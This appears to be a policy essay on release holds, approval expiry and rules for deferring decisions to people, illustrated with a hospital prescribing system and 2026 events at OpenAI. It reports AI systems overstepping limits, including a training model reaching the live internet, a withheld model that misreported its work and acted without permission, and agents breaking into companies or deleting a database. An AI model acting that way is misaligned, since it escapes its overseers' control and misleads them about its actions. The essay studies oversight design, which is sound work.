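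OpenAI's commitment is weaker. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides the release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It attaches similar conditions to outside tests of its safeguards. The internal group that advises on releases "may" seek an independent expert's opinion, and the company's leaders make the final decision. OpenAI has often used outside testers, as it did for the gpt-oss models, but it could have released those models without them and still met this commitment. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company planned to rewrite its safety rules.

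Illinois will begin to hold developers to their published frameworks in 2028, so the wording of those frameworks will have legal consequences. A company that promises an outside test before every release could face a penalty for missing one, but it could skip the test and still pass its audit if it had promised one only "when feasible." The law therefore gives developers a reason to make vaguer promises. Illinois could remove that incentive by adding a minimum requirement to the Act, such as an outside test of every new model that crosses a stated danger threshold.

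## Rules that hold back a training run or a release

A developer that promises to delay "unsafe" models can keep its promise without delaying any, because it decides what counts as unsafe. A release trigger reduces that freedom. The developer, a customer or a regulator states, before anyone knows the result, the observable condition that will hold back a training run, a release or a new use. A usable trigger has six parts: a measurement, a threshold, a margin for measurement error, a default that applies until the question is settled, a named person or body who may lift the hold, and an expiry date for any approval.

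### A complete rule for the fourth hospital

Suppose the fourth hospital starts by letting the prescribing system suggest changes but not make them. Its contract with the supplier could set these conditions for going further:

| Part | The hospital's rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Pharmacists check 10,000 orders and count the suggestions that would have harmed a patient | The supplier counts only overdoses |
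| Threshold | Fewer than 5 harmful suggestions per 10,000 orders | Any count is acceptable |
| Margin for error | 95% confidence that the true rate is below the threshold | A dangerous system passes by luck |
| Default | The system only makes suggestions until the hospital decides | The supplier switches it on while the pharmacists are still checking |
| Who lifts the hold | The hospital's medical director | The supplier declares its own system safe |
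| Expiry | After a year, or earlier if the supplier changes the model or the hospital puts it to a new use | An old approval covers a system nobody has tested |

Under this rule, the system passes a check of 10,000 orders only if the pharmacists find at most one harmful suggestion. Two would be too many, even though that rate seems well below the limit, because a system with a true rate of 6 per 10,000 would produce two or fewer about 6% of the time. The pharmacists therefore could not be 95% confident that the true rate was below the limit. If they checked 40,000 orders, the system could pass with as many as 12 harmful suggestions, because a larger sample reduces the effect of chance.

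Testing a frontier model on a larger sample can still miss some of its abilities, because the testers may not know how to bring them out. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's first safety framework, Mowshowitz argued that no team of testers can draw out a model's full abilities the way internet users will after release, and that developers have to allow for this when they set their thresholds. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets separate thresholds for general capability, "pre-hazard" abilities and hazardous ones, so that a developer can begin expensive testing well before a model is dangerous.

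The default matters most when a review runs late. If the developer may then go ahead, as under the proposal for CAISI, a shortage of staff at the reviewer can have the same effect as an approval.

Company policies can also be vague about who may lift a hold. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that when a model reaches an alert threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" three named councils approve the response. The rule joins them with "and/or", so no particular council has to agree.

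### Choosing what sets off a hold

Capability scores can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently" minimised the risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. However, capability scores don't measure how a model behaves, and a weaker model may be more reckless than a capable one. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to meet EU law and which depends on legal thresholds for computing power. The *Preparedness Framework* does not use those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently, so a model could fall under one framework and not the other.

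Incidents are harder to explain away than test scores, but they come late and trigger a hold only if someone notices them. Anthropic's models broke into three companies, and nobody noticed for months. A developer that relied only on incidents would face fewer holds if it monitored its models less carefully.

A change to the system is much easier to observe. The supplier knows when it has updated its model, and the hospital can check the version number. There are many updates and most are harmless, but Knight Capital's faulty code was also an update. Reviewers could manage a short review of each change and a full review of changes to the model or its permissions. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a safety document for updated versions of two GPT-6 models on 7 October 2026 and another for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, so a frontier developer can evidently document changes less than three weeks apart.

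New uses can raise the risk even when the model stays the same. A model that summarises documents becomes more dangerous when a customer's employee lets it edit production code. Often only the customer knows this has happened, so the customer should be required to report it or to stop and ask.

A rule based on unresolved defeaters is the one most closely tied to the safety case. Almost every case has some unresolved defeaters, so a workable rule would hold back a release only when nobody has estimated the risk from a defeater, or when the estimate exceeds a stated limit. An outside reviewer should be able to add defeaters to the list.

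These triggers work better together. A change or a new use is a reason for another review, scores and defeaters help reviewers decide whether to go ahead, and an incident can show that an earlier decision was wrong.

### OpenAI's holds in 2026

OpenAI held back training or releases several times in 2026, and it announced two further kinds of check. It made every decision itself.

| Decision | What set it off | Who decided | Who lifted it | Outsiders' part |
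|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown announced on 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that the Astra model might be Critical for hacking | OpenAI | OpenAI | No approval required |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the live internet | OpenAI | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research reported flaws three weeks after training resumed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, 28 September | Poor results on honesty and on staying within permission | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns | Nobody | Comment after the decision |
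| Guidelines on safety cases, 28 September | Continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning | OpenAI, under rules it was still writing | OpenAI | No approval required |
| Reviews described on 18 November | Moving a model from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | OpenAI | OpenAI | No approval required |

Both an incident and a capability score prompted the August slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the break-in and "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Acting on preliminary evidence is a sensible use of a margin, and OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It had concluded that Astra, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first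 model to receive this rating, and OpenAI required stronger safeguards before releasing it. The condition for ending the slowdown was less clear. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) reported a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. A fixed period is a poor condition for lifting a hold because it can end before the problem is fixed.

The September pause came closest to a complete trigger. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the company's controls, which in the terms of Assurance 2.0 was a defeater that reopened the safety case. The default was clear and extended beyond the affected run. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other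 training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the model's behaviour.

OpenAI said it would lift the pause once it had confirmed the fix and carried out more red-teaming. The first condition can be checked, but a company can meet the second even if its model does badly in the red-teaming. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes a vaguer condition, that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Neither version gave anyone outside the company a part in the decision.

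Training resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report published by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. (That report dates the original incident to 2 September, but IANS gives 20 September.) On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. This suggests that an outside search would have been more useful before 1 October, when the findings could still have affected the decision to resume. It does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, because the new flaws may have been less serious than the first.

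OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is the best evidence that a developer will give up a launch. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

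OpenAI did not state its threshold for release. Its comparison with the previous model suggests a rule that a new model must not be worse than the last, which is simple and needs no absolute standard. But such a rule would allow a bad model to have an equally bad successor, and a more capable model may need to be more honest than the last one because it can do more damage before anyone notices. NPR described the release as delayed, while Zeff reported that OpenAI would work on the safety of future models instead, which leaves this one on hold with no condition for its release.

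Scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but could not check whether it was justified. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, noted that the published information did not show how likely the model, Astra, was to cause harm. OpenAI released two sibling models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which may well have behaved better, but without a published threshold nobody outside the company can tell whether they passed a test that Astra failed. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests where a problem appeared may not remove the cause. A good condition for lifting a hold would therefore include new tests that the developer has not used in training.

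Under OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September, a training run would be held by default and could continue only once it had safety documentation. OpenAI wants the documentation to cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misbehaviour by models. But a developer could complete every document and still not have a sound argument for safety, so the rule also needs someone with the power to reject that argument. OpenAI calls these guidelines early and says it is still working on a framework to codify them.

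New uses trigger the reviews that OpenAI described in November. The reviews are hard to avoid by arguing about scores, because everyone can see when a model moves from researchers to other staff, or from staff to the public. They are less likely to catch gradual changes within a stage, such as employees giving a model wider permissions month by month.

OpenAI's leaders have the final say under the Preparedness Framework, though a board committee oversees their decisions. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions so they can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. That would give outsiders better information, but OpenAI's leaders could still lift their own holds. The US government's export-control order in June was a hold imposed by an outsider, but no published rule specified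 what would end it.

### How long an approval stays valid

A hold usually ends in an approval, which becomes less reliable as models improve. METR (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, reports that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues, then after *t* months the horizon has grown by a factor of

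2^(*t* / 3.6).

By this measure, models therefore become about 1.8 times as capable during a three-month review, like that of DeepMind's safety case, and about ten times as capable during a year between audits, as in Illinois.

The pace of AI progress matters less when reviewers approve one fixed version of a model for one use, because that version does not itself improve during the review. Users may still find better prompts or connect it to new tools. The pace matters a great deal when an approval also covers successors or the rest of a training programme. DeepMind's case covered immediate successors for four months, long enough for time horizons to grow by a factor of about 2.2.

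Suppose reviewers judge that their conclusion would still hold for a model *m* times as capable as the one they tested. If the review takes *r* months, the approval has

3.6 × log₂(*m*) − *r*

months left on the day they issue it. For a three-month review:

| Margin in the conclusion (*m*) | Months from the start of the review | Months left when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.1 | Already expired |
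| 2 times | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 times | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 times | 12.0 | 9.0 |

An approval that lasts a full year after a three-month review would have to hold for a model 18 times as capable as the one the reviewers tested. Few safety cases could support that, particularly if they argue that a model is too weak to do harm. That figure depends on the trend. If capability doubled every five months, it would grow by a factor of about 5.3 in a year instead of ten.

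Time horizon is also a rough proxy for danger. METR measures it largely on software tasks, which do not test whether a model is honest or respects its permissions, the two problems that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Time horizon also leaves out the strength of the safeguards, the number of users and what the model can access. A tenfold longer horizon might add little risk if safeguards improved as quickly, or raise risk far more than tenfold if it let models complete an attack unaided. METR's trend smooths out the jumps between releases.

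Developers could instead tie expiry to something they measure in each model. OpenAI's first framework called for new tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) doubled, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* gives a reason for such short intervals. In-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from material in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so an increase of threefold or less might change the risks. But compute is a poor guide to changes made after training, such as better tools.

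An approval should therefore name the exact model version and use, and expire when either changes. An expiry date is still useful in case someone misses a change. Reviewers could start work on a successor during its training and re-examine only the parts of the safety case that the new model affects. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies already planned evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment.

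### Changing a threshold after a model reaches it

A developer can also avoid a hold by changing the rule. If the fourth hospital's pharmacists found 7 harmful suggestions per 10,000 orders, the supplier might reply that the limit of 5 was always too strict, because the hospital's own doctors make 12 harmful errors per 10,000. The supplier may be right, but it would never have looked up the doctors' error rate if the system had passed. A developer that questions a threshold only after failing it will tend to find reasons to loosen it, even if it gives each reason honestly.

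Developers reasonably reply that early thresholds were guesses, and that nobody should have to follow a bad guess forever. METR notes that companies expected to update their policies as they learned more about the risks. But the early thresholds could have been too lenient as well as too strict. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* withdraws most of an initially favourable verdict on OpenAI's first thresholds and expresses hope that the company will lower them. If developers revised their thresholds only in response to better evidence, some revisions should make the rules stricter.

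OpenAI deserves some credit for declaring that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold instead of redefining the threshold to exclude it. However, its framework still leaves room to weaken the safeguards, because they must "sufficiently" minimise the risk and the company's leaders decide what is sufficient. A developer could keep a capability threshold unchanged for years while accepting weaker safeguards each time a model crossed it.

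A fair rule for revisions would let a developer tighten a threshold at once but apply a looser one only to later models, unless an outside reviewer agreed that the old threshold was mistaken. The developer would publish both versions and the evidence for the change. The same rule would apply to the standard for safeguards. It would sometimes delay a safe model because of an outdated threshold or standard, which could be very expensive for a frontier developer. The reviewer's power to grant exceptions limits that cost, provided the reviewer can act within weeks.

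Shared thresholds would make it harder for one company to change the rules alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require developers to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds, beginning with a check of how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to competitors, which common rules would prevent if everyone followed them. It suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The thresholds would change as confidence in safety improved, so the companies would still need a rule for revising them, and they might all prefer looser thresholds. The plan also leaves open where the first threshold would be and what a developer would have to show to pass it.

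## Rules that pass a single decision to a person

After a hospital approves the prescribing system, clinicians can still take over individual orders. Taking over every order would make the system pointless, so a rule for case deferral has to select the orders where a person is likely to do enough good to justify the time.

### Fixed rules for known gaps

The simplest rule passes every case in a known gap to a person, however confident the system is. The hospital's rule for patients under 18 works this way. If the system estimates a 1% risk of error on a child's order, nobody has the evidence to say whether the true risk is 1% or 20%.

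A fixed rule needs two defaults. An order with no birth date should go to a clinician, because the hospital can't tell whether the patient is a child. If no clinician is free, the system still should not decide. The hospital could send the doctor's original order to the pharmacy, as it did before it bought the system.

Fixed rules also suit AI agents. A company could require a person's approval for any command that deletes backups. This rule would have applied to the database deletion of April 2026, regardless of the agent's confidence.

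These rules are crude, though. Many children's orders are simple enough that the system would probably get them right, and a gap such as "unusual patients" is too vague for a fixed rule. For adult orders, the hospital needs a rule that depends on the risk of each order.

### Chow's rule and the cost of review

Chow's rule, from 1970, balances the risk of an error against the cost of passing a case on. Count an error as a loss of 1 and a deferral as a loss of *c*. If the system's decision has a probability *p* of being wrong, automating the case loses *p* on average and deferring it loses *c*. The system should therefore defer when

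*p* > *c*.

If *c* is 0.1, for example, the system should decide only the cases where it is at least 90% likely to be right.

This version treats every deferral as equally costly, but the person who receives the case may also be wrong, and more often on some cases than others. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state a more general rule. The system should defer when the expected loss from its own decision exceeds the expected loss from the person's decision plus the cost of review. If an error costs *L* whoever makes it, and the person errs with probability *q*, the system should defer when

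*p* × *L* > *q* × *L* + *c*,

which is the same as

*p* > *q* + *c* / *L*.

Suppose an error in the hospital costs 100, a review costs 2, and clinicians err in 3% of the orders they handle. The threshold is

3% + 2 / 100 = 5%.

At exactly 5%, the choice makes no difference because the automated decision and the clinician's decision both have an expected loss of 5. The clinician's total includes 3 for possible errors and 2 for the review.

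The threshold falls as the cost of an error rises, but never below the clinician's own error rate, here 3%. It falls to 3.2% if an error costs 1,000 and rises to 13% if an error costs 20. Even if review were free, a clinician who errs in 3% of cases would do worse than a system that errs in 2%. The threshold should be based on the clinician's error rate for the kind of order under review. Clinicians who err in 3% of all orders might err in 10% of orders for a rare disease, and the threshold for those orders would then be 12%.

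### When clinicians can take only half the orders

The hospital can apply the 5% threshold only if someone is available to do the reviews. Suppose it has 1,000 adult orders a day, of which 120 have a risk above 5%, but clinicians have time to review only 60. The 60 riskiest orders all have risks above 9% and average 15%. The other 60 have risks between 5% and 9% and average 7%.

The best response is to raise the threshold to 9%, so that clinicians see the 60 riskiest orders. The table compares this with the alternatives, counting only the 120 orders above 5%.

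| What the hospital does | Expected errors per day | Expected cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews none of the 120 | 13.2 | 1,320 |
| Reviews the first 60 to arrive | 8.4 | 960 |
| Hurries through all 120, and clinicians' error rate rises to 5% | 6.0 | 840 |
| Raises the threshold to 9% and reviews the 60 riskiest | 6.0 | 720 |
| Hires enough clinicians to review all 120 properly | 3.6 | 600 |

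The shortage of clinicians therefore costs the hospital 120 a day even if it responds optimally. Leaving the threshold at 5% and letting clinicians work through orders as they arrive costs another 240, because half of the riskiest orders go unreviewed.

In this example, hurrying prevents no more errors than the higher threshold does, and it takes twice as many reviews. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) addresses this problem in the deferral rule. Its system keeps a running count of the cases a person has taken, accounts for how that person's accuracy changes with workload, and sets lower and upper limits on the total.

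The hospital would choose a threshold of 9% if a review cost 6 instead of 2, since 3% + 6/100 = 9%. The extra 4 is the value of the review that some other order has to go without. The hospital can also use it to estimate the value of adding another clinician. Each additional review would at first save about 4 more than it cost, and this saving would shrink as the hospital reviewed orders with lower risks.

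A single budget for the whole hospital would not capture this limit. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) points out that a system with only a total budget can send every task to one cheap, accurate performer. In a hospital, such a system could send every difficult order to the best pharmacist if that pharmacist charged little, even though one person couldn't handle them all.

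Demand also varies during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the best policy for a language model that sends queries to a queue of experts. The model should defer when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the cost of the review plus the extra waiting that one more case would cause. The threshold depends on the length of the queue and the time left, so an order with an 8% risk might go to a clinician at a quiet moment but not when 20 others are waiting. Taking the queue into account made a difference only when experts could not clear each query before the next arrived.

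In this model, when the queue is full, the system has to make the decision itself. That may be acceptable for an adult order with an 8% risk, but it would break a fixed rule for children's orders, so the hospital should reserve some of its clinicians' time for them. The 60 reviews a day are the capacity left after setting that time aside.

### When a stated 4% risk is really 8%

The examples so far have assumed that the system's risk estimates are correct. Calibration is the match between the error probabilities a system assigns and its actual error rates. If the system assigns a 4% risk to each of 100 orders a day and the true figure is 8%, all of them fall below the 5% threshold and are automated. The hospital then gets 8 errors a day instead of the 4 it expected, at a cost of 800, whereas reviewing the orders would have cost 500.

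With only 60 reviews a day, correcting the figure would not change which orders clinicians see, because 8% is still below the raised threshold of 9%. But it would show the hospital that its shortage of clinicians was much worse than it had thought.

If the system always states half the true risk, the hospital can easily correct for this by doubling every figure or halving the threshold. A group of orders that mixes very different risks is harder to handle. Suppose 100 orders each have a stated risk of 4%, but 90 have a true risk of 2% and 10 have a true risk of 22%. The expected number of errors is 1.8 + 2.2 = 4, which matches the stated risk, so the system is perfectly calibrated on these orders. Yet the 10 dangerous orders still go through. The hospital needs other information, such as kidney function, to separate them from the rest.

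The hospital may also struggle to find out that the stated risks are wrong. If clinicians check only the orders the system defers, nobody learns whether the automated ones were correct. Saketos and colleagues, whose model has the same limitation, warn that a few early results can lead a system to overestimate its accuracy at one confidence level. It then stops deferring those cases, so it no longer gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm starts with a deliberately low estimate of its accuracy and defers more cases until it has enough evidence. This approach relies on the paper's assumption that experts are always right, so a hospital would have to allow for clinicians' mistakes.

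A simpler safeguard is to spend some reviews on randomly chosen orders that the system rates as safe. If 6 of the 60 daily reviews went to such orders, 6 others with risks of about 9% would go unreviewed. That would add about 36 to the daily cost of 720, even if the random checks corrected nothing. In a month, the hospital would check 180 of these orders and should find about 2 errors if their true error rate is 1%, but about 7 if it is 4%. The checks could therefore reveal a large calibration error within a month or two, but not a flaw that affects one order in 2,000.

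### Training a system to defer

The rules so far take the automated system as given and choose a threshold for it. *Learning to defer* trains the rule for passing cases to a person, using records of how well people decide the same cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the idea with an example about skin cancer. A model is inaccurate on melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide them itself despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proved that their approach reduces to the older one when the person's expected loss is the same on every case.

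Researchers tested systems that learn when to defer to a person. Data on real decisions was hard to obtain, so they simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent. Learning to defer made the systems more accurate or fairer overall, even when the simulated people were flawed. But the researchers chose the pattern of the simulated errors, and real people's errors may be less predictable.

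Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the method a firmer mathematical basis. They assign a loss of 1 to each wrong decision, whether the model or the person made it. The rule that minimises this loss is to defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This is the expected-loss rule with all errors weighted equally and no penalty for review. The paper also shows how to add such a penalty.

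Developers who know the best rule still need a way to train a system to follow it. They train neural networks by making many small adjustments, each in the direction that reduces the loss. A count of errors can't serve as that loss, because most small adjustments change no decisions and so leave the count the same. Developers therefore train on a smooth substitute for the count, called a surrogate loss.

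Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives a score to each answer and to deferral, and the scores add up to 1. The loss on each training case is

−log(score of the correct answer) − *e* × log(score of "defer"),

where *e* is 1 if the expert got that case right and 0 otherwise. The loss falls as the model gives a higher score to the correct answer. When the expert was right, it also falls as the model gives a higher score to deferral. If the model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right and the expert has a 97% chance, the lowest average loss comes from scores of about 0.46 for the answer and 0.49 for deferral. The system takes the higher score and defers, as the best rule requires.

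A surrogate is called *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the true loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) explain that the usual guarantee of consistency assumes training can choose from every possible function, whereas a real model can represent only some of them. They develop surrogates with guarantees that take the type of model into account.

A model's limits are also a reason to train it to decide and to defer at the same time. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, in which an expert is always right about the larger group and the model can only separate categories with a straight line. If the model is trained without taking the expert into account, it is fitted to both groups and will probably do badly on both. Training it to defer as well lets it leave the larger group to the expert and fit its line to the smaller one.

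A hospital can rarely do this, because the supplier owns the model and retraining a large one is expensive. Soen and colleagues study the more practical case in which the model stays fixed and only the deferral rule is learned. Learning the rule still requires records of clinicians deciding the kinds of orders the system now handles, which become scarcer the longer the system runs.

### Choosing among several experts

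Hospitals also have more than one kind of clinician. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the best rule for deferring to one of several experts when all errors are equally bad. The model decides the case when its best answer is at least as likely to be right as any expert's. Otherwise, the case goes to the expert most likely to be right.

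Training such a system can go wrong even when its loss has been proven consistent. If the loss rewards every expert who got a case right, cases with many correct experts have too much influence on the training. One recent method rewards only the correct expert with the highest score, but it pushes down the scores of the other correct experts, so an expert who scores higher early in training can stay ahead permanently. For example, a kidney specialist could lose cases to a general pharmacist just because the specialist started with a slightly lower score.

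Montreuil and colleagues instead separately estimate each expert's chance of being right. In simulations, their method kept sending cases to rare specialists. It also beat a standard method in all 36 matched comparisons on a set of clothing pictures, though that task is very different from prescribing drugs.

The choice of expert can depend on what information the system sends with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that chooses the combination of expert and information with the lowest expected loss, including the fees for both. A junior pharmacist with a new kidney test might be a better choice than a senior one without it. The system has to choose before it sees the test result, so it can rely only on how much such results usually help.

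### A guarantee from 999 past cases

Unlike the methods above, conformal risk control (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) guarantees that automated errors will stay below a stated limit. It only needs a set of past cases with known answers, called calibration cases, that the developer did not use to train the system. The system's own risk estimates don't have to be correct.

Suppose the hospital has 999 such orders and wants no more than 2% of all orders to be both automated and wrong. For any cutoff on the stated risk, it can count how many of the 999 the system would have automated and got wrong. Tightening the cutoff can only reduce that number. The hospital chooses the loosest cutoff that satisfies

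*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R* + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *n* is the number of calibration cases, *R* is their average loss, *B* is the largest possible loss on one case, and α is the target. Here each automated error is a loss of 1 and everything else is a loss of 0, so *B* is 1. With 999 cases and a target of 2%, the condition becomes

(errors + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.02,

so at most 19 of the 999 orders may be both automated and wrong.

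The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next order, whose correct answer nobody knows yet, is an error. Even then, there are at most 20 errors among the 1,000 orders. If the next order comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so the chance that it is an error is at most 2%.

The guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. The hospital has only one set, which may be unrepresentative. With 999 cases, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the cutoff will allow a true error rate above 2.5%. In an experiment on marking tumours in images, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour that the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard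 deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

The 2% is also a share of all orders, including those that clinicians handle. If clinicians took half the orders, the system could be wrong on 4% of the ones it decided. A hospital might prefer to limit the error rate among automated orders alone, but tightening the cutoff does not always reduce that rate. For example, if the system decides 100 orders and gets 4 wrong, a tighter cutoff that sends 20 of the correct ones to clinicians raises the error rate from 4% to 5%.

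*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a guarantee for this situation, but the guarantee weakens the further the cutoff is expected to move when one calibration case is removed. With 999 cases and a 2% target, each place the cutoff is expected to move in the ranking adds about 0.2 percentage points, so an expected shift of five places would weaken the guarantee from 2% to about 3%. Angelopoulos expects small shifts when the system ranks its cases reasonably well.

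Finally, the guarantee does not protect any particular group. If 6% of orders were for children and the system got 30% of those wrong, the errors would amount to only 1.8% of all orders, and the hospital could still meet its 2% target. The fixed rule for children should therefore apply first, and the hospital should calibrate the system on the remaining adult orders.

A cutoff that meets the target may send clinicians more orders than they can handle. The hospital then has to hire more clinicians, accept a higher target or use the system for fewer kinds of orders. If it loosened the cutoff to match its staffing, the guarantee would no longer hold.

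### When new cases differ from the old ones

The proof depends on the next case being just like the calibration cases, in the sense that shuffling them all together would make no difference. At the fourth hospital, which stocks different drugs, this is false. Suppose 10% of its orders involve drugs that never appeared in the calibration set, and the rest resemble the old orders. The calibration says nothing about the new 10%, and in the worst case the system could automate them all and get them all wrong. The hospital could then promise only that automated errors would stay below

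90% × 2% + 10% = 11.8%.

The true rate may be far lower, but the 999 old orders cannot show that.

If the new hospital has the same kinds of orders in different proportions, it can correct for the difference by weighting the calibration cases, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do. If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital, each of their orders counts double. Weighting works only if the correct decision for a given order is the same at both hospitals, and it can't help with a drug missing from the calibration set.

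Changing the model's settings can break the guarantee even if the cases stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models on four datasets, varying two settings after calibration. One was temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The other was quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Tests run under the calibration settings substantially overstated how reliable the models would be under other settings. A supplier might regard either change as routine maintenance, so the hospital's contract should require recalibration after both.

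### Which gaps each trigger misses

Besides using fixed rules, a hospital could pass a decision to a person when confidence is low, the input is unfamiliar, models disagree, or the stakes are high. The table compares these options on the hospital's three gaps.

| Trigger | Children's orders | New drugs at the fourth hospital | Blood thinner doses set slightly too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient under 18 | Catches all with correct birth dates | Misses adults' orders | Misses adults' orders |
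| Low confidence | Catches those with a high stated risk | Catches those with a high stated risk | Misses them if the stated risk is low |
| Unfamiliar input | Catches most if the training data had few children | Catches most | Misses them, because the drug is common |
| Disagreement between models | Catches some | Catches some | Misses them if both models learned the same flaw |
| High stakes | Catches dangerous drugs only | Catches dangerous drugs only | Catches them all, but clinicians may approve the dose |

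The most common rule passes a decision to a person when the model's confidence is low, and its main weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) studied language models that can either answer a question or decline. One popular measure of confidence is how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when it is asked the same question several times. They found that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. On general-knowledge questions, many of one Qwen model's answers showed no variation, and these included both correct and incorrect answers, so no threshold on that measure could separate them.

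The problem was worst at strict error limits, which matter most for safety. When Phillips and colleagues set such limits for another model on biomedical questions, its actual error rate stayed well above them. Adding a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer will be correct, usually helped. But on the hardest medical questions, adding it to the repeated-question measure did not reliably improve calibration. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and frontier models may fail differently. Even so, a hospital should test its trigger at the error rate it needs, because a measure that detects errors well on average can still fail at strict limits.

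A trigger for unfamiliar inputs can catch some confident errors because it depends on how many similar cases the developer had, not on the model's confidence. It fails when the correct decision for a familiar kind of case changes. If a manufacturer doubled the strength of a common tablet, the order would look like thousands of earlier ones, but the old dose would now be wrong. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) draws the same distinction between missing data and a changing world. When the problem was missing data, deferring the least certain cases steadily improved accuracy on the rest, including in hospital triage data. When film-goers' tastes changed, deferring cases based on the number of past ratings did no better than deferring at random.

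Doku also tested a classifier that learned from past errors to recognise exceptional cases. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.71 on its training data and about 0.62 on new data. A hospital that based its trigger on past mistakes might therefore miss many new ones.

Disagreement between models was more reliable under change in Doku's tests, though it did not solve the problem. Its value depends on how different the models are. If two models each get 4% of orders wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.16% of orders. If half of each model's errors are shared, both will be wrong on at least 2%. Two models trained on the same hospital records could easily share the blood thinner flaw, and running the same model twice is an even weaker check.

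Sending high-stakes decisions to a person is the best way to catch errors the system is confident about, since a drug's danger does not depend on the system's confidence. For example, a hospital could send every blood thinner order to a clinician. But this quickly uses up the clinicians' review time, and it misses decisions whose stakes are not obvious. An AI agent might take a series of steps that each look harmless but together give it access to something important.

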